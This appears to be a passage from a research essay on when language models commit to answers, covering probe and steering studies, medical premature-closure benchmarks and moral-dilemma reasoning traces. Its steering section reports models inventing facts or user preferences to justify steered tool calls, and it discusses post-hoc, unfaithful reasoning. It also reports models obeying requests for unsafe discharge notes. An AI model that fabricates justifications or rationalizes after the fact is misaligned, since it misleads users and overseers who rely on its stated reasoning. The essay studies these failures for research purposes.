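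Difficulty may not be the main influence, however. Scalena and colleagues found that it mattered less than the model's family. By contrast, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between tasks and no significant difference between its four main models. Its internal signal was the probability a model gave to the *correct* answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong answer would look undecided. Across nine models, this signal and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on whether the model had reached the answer. The three studies used different models and measures, which may be why their results differ.

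### Decisions that a probe can read before the first word

The strongest evidence that models commit to an answer before any reasoning comes from the tool-choice experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues. For both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, the probe's AUC just before the first word was above 0.9 on both sets of test questions. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the probe's accuracy dropped, but it was nearly perfect by the end, so the models seem to have become less settled for a while.

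To find a direction for steering, the researchers averaged the internal numbers over cases that ended in a tool call, did the same for cases that did not, and took the difference between the two averages, *v*. To steer a model with internal state *h*, they replaced it with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where a positive α pushes towards calling the tool and a negative one pushes away from it. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, while a push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

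Two AI judges compared the steered traces with the originals. On one set of questions, they agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, the model had invented a fact, a default setting or a user preference to justify the call. Steering a model away from a tool more often made it hesitate. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, for example, Qwen had the tool it needed, but under steering it questioned whether the city's name was in the right format and finally asked the user for more details.

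In these traces, the models defended a decision that was really caused by the researchers' push, so the traces are clear cases of rationalization. They are weaker evidence that the models had decided in advance. The researchers kept pushing while the models read the question, reasoned and answered, so the push may have worked by changing the reasoning itself.

Their comparison of steering with and without reasoning supports that interpretation. At the strongest setting, steering Qwen towards a tool call flipped 62% of its decisions on the first set of questions with reasoning switched on, but 29% with it off. Steering flipped more decisions with reasoning on in all four such comparisons. If the model only added reasoning to a decision it had already made, switching reasoning on should not make the decision so much easier to change.

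### Timing commitment to the token

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, offer a more exact definition, which needs neither a trained probe nor sampled answers. At each token, Zhang and colleagues calculate how likely the model is to continue with a "yes" verdict and how likely with a "no":

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

If δ is 2, the model favours "yes" by about 88% to 12%. The commitment time is the first token at which the eventual answer is ahead by at least δ and after which it stays ahead. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and where the answer appears in the text.

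Suppose a verdict of "yes" appears at token 43. At token 10, δ is 2.5, but at token 18 it falls to −0.5, so the early preference does not count. At token 26, δ reaches 2.2 and stays positive. The commitment time is 26 and the lead is 17 tokens.

The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, simple tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even, and made it write several lines before its verdict. Across tasks, the model settled on an answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before stating it, and the verdict appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens. The gap was longest when the task was to decide whether one sum was larger than another. On that task, the model settled after about five tokens on average and was right 84% of the time. In eight cases it settled early on a wrong answer, so the measure detects a stable preference, whether or not it is correct.

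Zhang and colleagues caution that a positive lead does not prove that the later text is unfaithful, has no effect or merely rationalises. Steering δ shifted it slightly but did not reliably change the answers. The commitment time is also known only in hindsight, because at token 10 nobody could tell that the preference would soon reverse.

The definition is also limited for ethical questions because it requires a fixed list of answers, and the experiments used only two. A researcher could track "tell him" against "keep the promise" through a trace about Nadia, but the calculation would miss a model moving towards a third answer, such as giving her brother until Sunday to speak up.

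### Are dilemmas more like recall or hard problems?

None of these studies of timing used moral dilemmas, so we don't know which of their results would carry over to them. A general-knowledge question has an answer the model may have stored in training, while a hard science problem has one it must work out. Nadia's case partly resembles each. It requires no calculation, so a model could lean towards a verdict before writing anything, but more facts would not settle whether the promise or the savings matter more.

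The closest test to a moral one is in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, where Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models whether various social interactions were acceptable. Probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before any reasoning was written (AUC of at least 0.993), and writing out the reasoning hardly changed accuracy. On logic puzzles, where reasoning usually helped, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88. The social questions therefore behaved like easy recall. However, these questions had accepted answers, unlike dilemmas, and the models tested were not reasoning models.

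An answer that a probe can read early may still be open to change. The same models were also tested on spotting anachronisms, and probes again read their answers early with almost perfect accuracy. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version, more than half of each model's answers changed, though in this case it would have been better to keep the early answers.

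Models may also answer some famous dilemmas from memory. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models all approved of diverting a runaway trolley to kill one worker and save five. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models made nearly the same choices on four of six textbook dilemmas but were more divided on the other two, which involve an overcrowded lifeboat and whether to steal a drug for a dying wife. Training data probably includes many discussions of the trolley problem, so a quick verdict on it may be weak evidence of how a model would handle a user's own problem.

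Other evidence suggests that writing can affect what models do in moral cases. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that tend to act against their own stated moral judgment. Asking them to think about what was at stake brought their actions closer to that judgment, more so than a non-moral writing task of the same length. One model was affected even though a length limit cut off its reasoning in 92% of runs. About a third of the effect in that model came from naming the relevant moral rule, so part of the benefit may come from a reminder rather than deliberation.

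The methods could be applied to dilemmas. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that tracks whether a moral judgment permits or forbids something, so a probe could in principle follow a verdict through a trace. For Nadia's case, the most useful experiment would combine forced early answers with a change in the facts. In one version her brother has arranged to tell their father on Sunday, and in the other he has not. If, from the first checkpoint on, the forced answers are "wait until Sunday" in the first version and "tell him" in the second, the model committed early but took the plan into account. If they are "tell him" in both, and the trace never gives a good reason for ignoring the plan, premature closure becomes a much more plausible explanation.

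## Premature closure when language models diagnose patients

Most medical test cases come with a known diagnosis, so researchers can check whether a language model's early answers are worse than its later ones. An early answer can be wrong because the model stopped before the decisive evidence arrived, or because it neglected evidence it had already read. The doctors who treated the woman with tuberculosis made both mistakes. They settled on heart failure before her old records arrived, and they gave too little importance to the weight loss they already knew about.

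Waiting for more facts can help a model that stops too soon, but it is less likely to help one that neglects the facts it already has. *CLIMB* (2026), a test built from patients with several diseases at once, cautions that concepts from research on doctors' errors do not identify the mechanism behind a model's failure. A model can behave like a doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early, but for quite different reasons.

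### Questions without a right answer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) define premature closure as a model committing to an answer when it would be safer to ask for clarification, abstain, send the patient for urgent care or refuse. They tested five models, first on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set drawn from US medical licensing exams. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and allowed the models to abstain. The models still chose an option on 55% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 81% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the altered questions.

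This is an imperfect measure of stopping too soon, because the altered question still describes the patient in full, and a doctor who recognised the disease would only have to notice that it was not on the list. A model that picks a wrong option may be overconfident in that diagnosis, or it may have a policy of giving its best guess on every exam question, even when unsure. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. Better-calibrated confidence would address the overconfidence, but changing the policy calls for training in when to ask or abstain.

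Handler and colleagues also tested the models on 861 open-ended health questions, which they answered inappropriately 30% of the time on average. The models did worst when a question left out important context but contained no sign of danger, answering without seeking clarification 73% to 96% of the time. When a question left out important context but hinted at an emergency, the failure rate was 5% to 36%.

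The average was 78% on a further 191 questions, which physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. One question described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Four of the five models went along with the plan.

Some of these failures are not premature closure as doctors use the term. Models sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis and wrote the discharge notes anyway, which looks more like obedience. In another example, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes for a patient's trembling hands. The researchers count this as premature closure because the model lacked context, but listing several causes keeps the alternatives open. The main results also depend on grading by GPT-5.4, which was one of the models tested, though a second AI grader agreed with it fairly well.

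The researchers then added a safety instruction, which on the multiple-choice questions required the models to abstain unless they were highly confident in an option. The average share of altered questions that the models answered fell from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. The other four models' accuracy on intact questions fell by only about one percentage point.

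On the open-ended questions, the models were instructed to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to admit uncertainty if information was missing. Failure rates fell by 4 to 8 percentage points on the ordinary questions and by 9 to 20 points on the provocative ones, where every model still failed more than half the time.

These instructions helped the models more than warnings about bias helped doctors, perhaps because they told the models exactly what to do when unsure. They seem to have made the models less willing to answer, but nothing in the results shows that the models became better at weighing one diagnosis against another. The benefit may be smaller when a case unfolds in stages. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which used psychiatric cases, prompts about abstaining recovered only a little of the accuracy that models lost when they received information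 piece by piece.

### How much depends on the answer format

A prompt with four lettered options may push a model to pick one even if it allows abstention, though the open-ended results suggest that this is not the whole cause. One team reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their prompt required a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and banned clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then tested the effect of the format directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

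Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested models on cases they wrote themselves. In one case, an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter runs and all 25 of the free-text runs. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The effect reversed with the original team's cases. Six models underestimated the urgency of the four clear emergencies in 17% of answers to the original prompt. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and let the models reply freely, and 21% when the models had to answer those same messages with a letter. But in every free-text answer counted as an error, the model had told the patient to get care the same day, which the graders had scored as C, "within 24–48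 hours". In many replies, the models also made their advice depend on something they asked the patient to check.

A test's format can therefore make a model appear to fail in one case and hide a failure in another. A figure such as 81% depends on the prompt and grading scale as well as the model. The same would be true of results from a test that let a model choose only between "tell him" and "keep the promise" in Nadia's case.

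### Cases that arrive in pieces

Researchers who study premature closure have to control when the evidence arrives. For the MINT test in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 written cases into short pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one version, the diagnostic question and its answer options came first. After each piece, the model could wait, answer or change its answer, and its instructions were to wait if it had too little information. In the other version, the question came last, so the model had the whole case before it answered.

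Fang and colleagues report that asking the question last raised the accuracy of models' first committed answers by an average of 20.1 percentage points across models and question sets. The largest gain was 62.6 points, when a medical model called Med42-v2-70B rose from 29.3% to 91.9% on one set of skin cases. This is an extreme example, because when the question came first, that model answered in 99.9% of cases before receiving any information about the patient.

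A first answer need not be the last one, however. The table shows the accuracy of four models on the 600 MedQA cases:

| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

The first three models often answered too early, but by the end they were about as accurate as when they had waited. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in fewer than 2%. These models committed early without much closure, but this would still do harm if a user acted on the first answer. Med42-v2-70B's final accuracy was almost 11 points lower than when the question came last, so it may not have corrected some of its early mistakes.

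Waiting longer also had a drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited much longer to answer than GPT-5-mini, but when the question came first, it gave no final answer in 22% of the MedQA cases.

The researchers also varied when the laboratory results appeared, since they expected these to prompt models to answer. In ten-turn cases where such results are central to the diagnosis, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after them 88% of the time when they came at turn 2, and 16% of the time when they came at turn 5. But the timing of the results had little effect on the accuracy of its first answers, which was 76.8% with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones.

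Fang and colleagues nevertheless advise saving such evidence for later, to prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. But that figure matches the effect of moving the question rather than the evidence. With the laboratory results late in both versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.1% on its first answers when the question came first and 92.4% when it came last.

### Holding models back until the evidence is enough

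In Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, a model's first answer was final. The researchers took 1,050 published case reports, cut each into about 26 facts and gave the model ten possible diagnoses. They then marked the point at which the evidence became sufficient. If *C*(*t*) is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the first *t* facts, that point is

$$t^* = \min\{t : C(t) = \{\text{correct diagnosis}\}\}$$

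One patient was a 56-year-old man whose hearing had worsened for a year. The first eight facts, including a dull, thick eardrum and muddy material in the middle ear, did not settle the diagnosis. The ninth was that a tissue sample contained branching fungal threads. This left a fungus ball as the only possible diagnosis, so *t*\* is 9. A model that answered "fungus ball" after the sixth fact would be right, but Feng and colleagues would still count the answer as premature.

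This standard is stricter than the one doctors use, since they often act on a diagnosis that is merely probable. But only 10% to 47% of the models' answers before *t*\* were correct, depending on the model. The nine models answered that early in 16% (Kimi-K2.5) to 99% (Qwen3-8B) of cases.

In an experiment they call Natural Gate, the researchers reran every case in which a model had answered too early. Whenever the model tried to answer before *t*\*, the software blocked the answer, left it out of the conversation and supplied the next fact. From *t*\* onwards, the model could answer or keep waiting. Accuracy on these cases rose by between 29.6 and 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen3.8-27B, it rose from 47.1% to 82.8%. The gate corrected a wrong answer in 38.8% of that model's cases and made a correct answer wrong in 3.1%.

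The gains ranged from 5.3 to 44.9 points over all 1,050 cases, because some models had answered early far more often than others. The gate needs someone who knows when the evidence is sufficient, so nobody could use it on a real patient.

The researchers also took the wrong early answers and checked which diagnosis the model ranked first when given all the facts up to *t*\*. It was the correct one in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, though in many of these *t*\* came several facts after the early answer. When some models had answered exactly one fact too soon, they ranked the correct diagnosis first after the next fact at a rate 20 to 33 percentage points above the accuracy of their original answers. The models therefore had much of the knowledge they needed. But these checks left out the model's earlier answer, so they can't show whether it would have changed its diagnosis after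 committing to one.

Longer reasoning made premature closure worse. When the researchers switched on the thinking mode of seven models, the share of early answers rose to between 94% and 99.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share rose from 25% to 97%, and the accuracy of its answers fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The doctors' trials suggested that extra thinking would have little effect, but here it did a lot of harm, and the study does not establish why. One possibility is that a model's own reasoning after every fact leads it to commit to one of the ten diagnoses.

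Feng and colleagues then built a more practical control. The model could consult a reference work on the findings that distinguish similar diseases, and a separate call to the same model had to approve each proposed diagnosis and cite the supporting facts. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models. The largest gain went to Claude Opus 4.8, which on its own had left 60% of cases unanswered, so the system also helped a model that waited too long. In a 200-case test, removing the reference work lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the reviewer lowered it by 3.5 to 9. The benefit of the reference work fits the Brazilian trial, in which residents did better after studying what distinguishes similar diseases.

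Developers can also train a model to wait. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small model to either diagnose or defer at each point in a medical conversation. The training penalised any diagnosis during the opening exchanges, even a correct one, and penalised a wrong first diagnosis more than never giving one. The model's first diagnosis was right in 76.7% of simulated ambulance calls but only 51.2% of recorded history-taking exams. In both sets, it made fewer errors from its first diagnosis onwards than any other method tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol.

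### Failing to ask for the evidence

In those tests, the model received each new fact without having to ask for it, but doctors have to ask. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) finds that models that diagnose complete cases well struggle to identify and obtain the right evidence as a case develops.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and in each round a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving its diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds, but only 26% in the third, which contained the genetic results that often decide treatment. Several models requested only one or two items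 in that round. Models that gathered more information scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), although more capable models may simply do both better.

Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully right in the third round. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems, because 51% of the correct first diagnoses also got worse. In most of those cases, the model still had the right disease but did not name the exact subtype, which the third round required. Failing to ask for the genetic results could explain the missing subtype just as well as attachment to a first idea could.

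Reading a model's reasoning trace is a poor way to detect premature closure, because the model can reason well about the facts it has and still lack the one that matters. An AI grader rated 91% of the traces at or above a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning and found premature closure or any other reasoning error in only 9%. Most models' traces scored slightly higher in the third round than in the first, even though by then the models had almost stopped asking for information.

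### Neglecting evidence already in view

The clearest example of neglect comes from triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models nurse–patient conversations and asked them to rate urgency from 1 to 5 at five points in each. They scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with larger penalties for larger misses. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given complete written records. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and did not improve significantly as they were given more of the conversation.

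The researchers then deleted parts of the conversations. Removing the first four turns, in which the patient states the main complaint, affected the scores at every later point, while removing later turns made almost no difference. The models could find the important content in those later turns when asked, including warning signs of serious illness, but they did not use it well. In four models, the researchers tracked the surprisal of the correct level, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Surprisal rose by 0.74 to 1.82 between the first point and the last, so a typical *p* fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value as the evidence accumulated.

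Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, but one of their tests complicates that explanation. When they moved the complaint to the end of the conversation, the final scores returned to normal. A model that relied too much on whatever it read first should have done worse. These models seem to rely too much on the complaint wherever it appears, and making them wait before diagnosing would not correct that.

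In another test, the models could choose when to commit to an answer. On 50 conversations, the best model scored 0.295. Three experienced clinicians, who tended to wait longer, scored 0.89 to 0.94.

Feng and colleagues found further signs of neglect. They inserted a misleading finding just after *t*\*, when the evidence already ruled out every other diagnosis. Models ranked the correct diagnosis first 4 to 18 points less often after a strongly misleading finding than after a weakly misleading one, even once they had seen every remaining fact. Shuffling the facts that came before *t*\* changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons, apparently mostly because models stopped at different points and so had seen different facts. When a model received all the facts up to *t*\* in both orders, the outcome still differed in up to 21% of cases, whereas Norman's Bayesian program would have given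 the same answer for both.

### What a dilemma in a single prompt can show

A model receives all of Nadia's case at once, so it cannot answer before it has the facts. When Fang and colleagues presented their cases this way, GPT-5-mini answered 95.5% of the MedQA questions correctly, and most of the problems with early answers disappeared. Presenting a moral dilemma all at once can therefore test only whether the model neglects something in it.

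A researcher could apply the triage study's method of deleting details to Nadia's case by removing her promise from the prompt and checking whether the model's verdict, or its confidence in it, changes. If neither changed in this one case, that would prove little, since the father's savings may outweigh the promise. But if removing promises made no difference across many cases, including some where little else was at stake, the model would be neglecting them.

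A single prompt can show that a model stops too soon only if the prompt leaves out something important and the model is allowed to reply with a question instead of a verdict.

In these medical studies, the models that did better by waiting also received new facts. A model that delays its verdict on Nadia's case gets only more of its own text. *MamaReason* (2026) offers some evidence of what that adds. When a clinical model's reasoning ended without a usable answer and the researchers let it continue, it mostly repeated the last diagnosis it had stated, although some of its later changes were improvements.

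## Whether models settle early on moral dilemmas

The most direct evidence on whether models take sides early in moral reasoning comes from disputes posted on Reddit. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked models to assign fault to the poster, the other party, both or neither, or to say that they needed more information.

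Most of the study concerns how the wording of a post affects the verdict, but an appendix examines how three reasoning models argued. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B each judged 1,200 texts (100 original posts and 1,100 altered ones) under three arrangements of the prompt. This produced 9,831 usable traces, averaging from 353 words for QwQ to 638 for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, graded nearly all of them.

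### Early stances and second thoughts

Gemini recorded early commitment when a trace took a side in the first third of its analysis, before weighing both sides. Gemini's instructions listed three signs: a verdict immediately after the summary, harsh words such as "selfish" about one party, and rhetorical questions that assume someone is to blame.

One poster had tried to nudge his girlfriend away from a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Gemini should count a trace as committing early if it retells the story and then begins, "He is being controlling," but not if it first weighs his worry against her right to decide for herself.

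Gemini also looked for checking, in which a model tests its own reasoning, for example by building the best case for the side it ends up blaming. It rated the checking strong if it could plausibly have changed the verdict and weak if it could not. The study does not report how often early commitment and strong checking occurred in the same trace, but subtracting one rate from the other gives a minimum for early stances that never met a strong check:

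| Model | Early commitment | Strong checking | Weak checking | Early commitment without strong checking (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 50.0% | 35.1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 21.5% | 64.1% | 34% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 14.0% | 72.0% | 54% |
| All three | 58.3% | 28.4% | 57.1% | 30% |

The last column is a closer measure of premature closure than the first. In at least 54% of its traces, QwQ took a side early and never seriously tested it. For Claude, the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. Almost all of QwQ's checking (95%) was plain reconsideration, such as "wait, am I being too harsh?" Among traces with any checking, QwQ built the opposing case in only 4%, compared with 19% for Claude.

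### How the measure affects the rate

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also measured early commitment without a grader, by searching each trace for the first phrase that took a side. That phrase appeared in the first 15% of the whole text in 8.9% of traces. When they excluded the opening summary, the first such phrase appeared in the first third of the remaining text in 58.2% of traces.

Suppose a trace has 400 words, the first 150 retell the story, and the first judgment comes at word 200. That is halfway through the full text but only 50 words into the 250-word analysis, which makes it early by the wider definition. Leaving out the summary makes sense, since a model that is retelling a story has not begun to weigh it. However, the researchers changed the cut-off at the same time, so their figures don't show how much of the increase comes from leaving out the summaries.

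The 58.2% almost matches Gemini's 58.3%, but the two methods may have flagged different traces. A word search can't detect whether a model has considered both sides, and it misses stances expressed without the listed phrases.

Measures based on forced early answers also depend on the chosen cut-off. Gai and colleagues classed 71 of 100 traces on an arithmetic puzzle as prematurely confident with their usual cut-off of 0.40, and 94 with a cut-off of 0.60.

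The Reddit study's figures for checking have a more serious problem, which is that the main text reports checking in 45.8% of traces and the appendix reports it in 85.6%. For QwQ alone, the figures are 63.0% and 86.0%. The paper does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Gemini graded the traces twice with different instructions, since the main text describes a comparison with human raters on 100 traces and the appendix describes one on 99, with different levels of agreement.

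If the appendix used a looser definition, that would explain its higher figure. It would also explain why the three models' rates are nearly identical there, at 85% to 86%, while the main text's figures imply that QwQ checked its reasoning far more often than the other two, which averaged about 37%. The rates of strong checking should be less affected, because a looser definition would mostly add weak cases. But Gemini and the human raters agreed on whether checking was strong or weak in only 79% of the traces they compared.

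### Does an early stance mean an early decision?

Gemini graded each trace with the final verdict visible, which risks the same hindsight bias as in reviews of diagnostic errors. If the verdict blames the poster, Gemini may treat "he tried to change her mind" as the start of an accusation.

The comparison with human raters provides some reassurance. They read only the summary and the first third of the analysis, and they agreed with Gemini about early commitment on 87% of 99 traces. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

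$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.87-0.55}{1-0.55}\approx 0.71$$

The study reports a κ of 0.71, which implies chance agreement of about 55%. Even if Gemini had wrongly found early commitment in every trace on which the raters disagreed, correcting for this would lower the overall rate only from 58% to about 45%. Hindsight therefore probably does not account for most of the result.

Human raters can't tell from the text whether an early stance reflects a decision inside the model. The grading did not require the early stance to match the final verdict, so a trace in which the model first blamed the poster and finally cleared him could count as early commitment. Models may also settle without stating an early stance. In general-knowledge tests by Boppana and colleagues, a probe could often read a model's answer well before it appeared in the text, so some of the 42% of traces without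 an early stance may have come from models that had already settled.

About half the disputes in the sample were far from plain, at least for models. This partly answers another objection, that many of the disputes may be so plain that an early verdict does no harm. The researchers took equal numbers of texts from four groups according to GPT-4.1's verdict: poster at fault, other party at fault, both, or neither. In the main study, verdicts of "neither" and "both" changed about half the time when the researchers altered a post without changing the underlying conflict, compared with 9% for "other party at fault".

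If traces are spread evenly across the cases, early commitment in every trace from the more stable half would account for only 50 of the 58 percentage points. The three models must therefore also have taken a side early in at least 16% of traces from the less stable half. The true share is probably higher, but the study does not break down early commitment by type of verdict.

The prompt may also have encouraged early stances, because it required models to pick a verdict from a fixed list, whereas a user in Nadia's position would usually just describe the problem. Early commitment occurred in 62.8% of traces when the prompt required the verdict before the explanation, and in 54.7% when similar instructions came in a separate system message.

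All three models date from early 2025, and they differed a good deal from one another, so current models may not score 58%.

### Switching between ethical theories

Another study seems to suggest that models do not settle early. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge 1,200 scenarios in four set steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including Kant's ethics of duty, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, according to how much the reasoning drew on each.

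The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Only 16% to 18% of traces kept the same theory throughout.

But a model can change its arguments without changing its verdict. A trace about Nadia might begin with her duty not to deceive her father, move on to his savings, end with what an honest daughter would do, and support "tell him" at every step. The changes may also be slight, since the leading theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points. An even split would give each theory 20, so a small shift could produce a new leader. All three models shifted towards utilitarian arguments at the third step, and the researchers acknowledge that their instruction to consider several perspectives may have caused this.

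Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Llama and Qwen at the end of each step. The probes predicted the mix of theories with 17% to 22% less error than predictions based only on the step number. This shows that the models' internal states carry some information about the kind of argument they are making. It doesn't show when the verdict became fixed, because the researchers did not train the probes to predict the verdict.

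They also tried to talk Llama and Qwen out of the judgments in 40 traces, using three kinds of persuasion. By their own account, the models changed or modified their judgment in 88% of attempts when the leading theory had switched during the trace, and in 68% when it had not. So most of these judgments were still open to revision, but that is not necessarily to the models' credit, since appeals to authority worked almost every time.

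### Verdicts before any reasoning

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tracked how a moral judgment builds up through a model's layers at the last position of the prompt, before the model writes anything. In Llama and Qwen models, the judgment reached half its final strength between 60% and 90% of the way through the layers. But the prompt asked for an immediate judgment, so the models had to form one at that position. They might not do so if they were free to reason first.

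The small models that Cox and colleagues tested did have that freedom, but their answers on whether an action was acceptable could still be predicted almost perfectly in advance. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 2% of these answers changed. A misleading argument changed 10% to 38% of them, fewer than on the anachronism questions. The items included "keeping things clean" and "telling on people", and few of them were hard to judge.

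Cox and colleagues repeated the probe test on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were considerably harder to predict in advance on every set of questions except the anachronisms, and steering hardly changed them. They suggest that a reasoning model decides more while it writes. They tested only one such model, but the result is a reason not to assume that reasoning models settle as early as other models on moral questions.

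The closest evidence on newer models comes from switching their reasoning on and off. For *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking on and three times with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reasons, so with thinking off a model had to give its verdict before writing any argument. This is much like a forced answer at the 0% checkpoint, except for Gemini 3 Flash, whose thinking could be reduced to a minimum but not turned off.

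Thinking changed 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Claude's stability may mean little, since it thought for an average of only 33 tokens, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

Thinking changed verdicts far more often on contested scenarios than on easy ones, a difference these averages don't show. With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 of the scenarios, and thinking changed only four of the roughly 395 verdicts on them. The reported totals imply that the other 21 or so changes were all on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed. Thinking therefore changed about one in five verdicts on those scenarios, and about one in three for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5.

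Some of those changes are probably noise, because a model that is close to undecided can give a different answer each time. When the verdict stayed the same, the model may have settled before it started thinking, or its thinking may have led it back to the answer it would have given anyway.

### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have used forced early answers or activation probes to find out when current reasoning models settle on a verdict in a contested moral dilemma. A research group could apply these existing methods to a recent open-weight model. It would need open weights to cut off and restart the model's reasoning traces and read its activations.

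The researchers would start with a set of plain and contested cases, sorted by how much people disagree about them. For each case, the model would write perhaps 20 complete traces. The researchers would cut each trace at the eleven checkpoints that Gai and colleagues used and collect 20 forced answers at every cut. If the true share of "tell him" at a checkpoint is *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *n* answers is

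$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 20 answers split evenly, the standard error is 11 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large shift but not a subtle one. The model should answer in its own words, and the researchers should sort the answers afterwards, so that an answer like "give him until Sunday" isn't forced into one of two fixed options. Extra checkpoints near the start would also help, since in *Principled Under Pressure* as few as 64 tokens of moral deliberation shifted one model's choices.

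A model starts every run of the same prompt in the same internal state, apart from tiny rounding differences. If 12 of the traces about Nadia end in "tell him" and eight in "keep the promise", the model cannot have settled on those verdicts in advance, so something it wrote must have separated the two groups. The researchers could look for the checkpoint at which the groups' forced answers diverge. Such cases may be rare, however. In Madur's experiment, each model answered every scenario three times, and its answers differed on at most seven of the 100 scenarios.

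When all 20 traces agree, the researchers would need to rely on the confidence trajectory. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) summarises a trajectory by the area under its curve, which would avoid some of the problems with ranks. Of the two invented trajectories that illustrated the ranking method, the early one has an area of 0.95 and the gradual one has an area of 0.51. The version that settles only at the end, which the ranking method wrongly treated as early, has an area of 0.19. A model that gives the same answer at every checkpoint scores 1.

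Probes could show whether the forced answers reflect a preference that was already present, but a probe that reads a single token may fail. Boppana and colleagues found that, in the middle of a trace, such probes did little better than guessing, while probes that combined information from all the tokens so far worked well.

None of this would distinguish a sound early verdict from premature closure, so the experiment should also vary when the model learns that the brother plans to tell their father on Sunday. Some runs would include this in the prompt, and others would add it in a message from Nadia after 20%, 50% or 80% of the trace.

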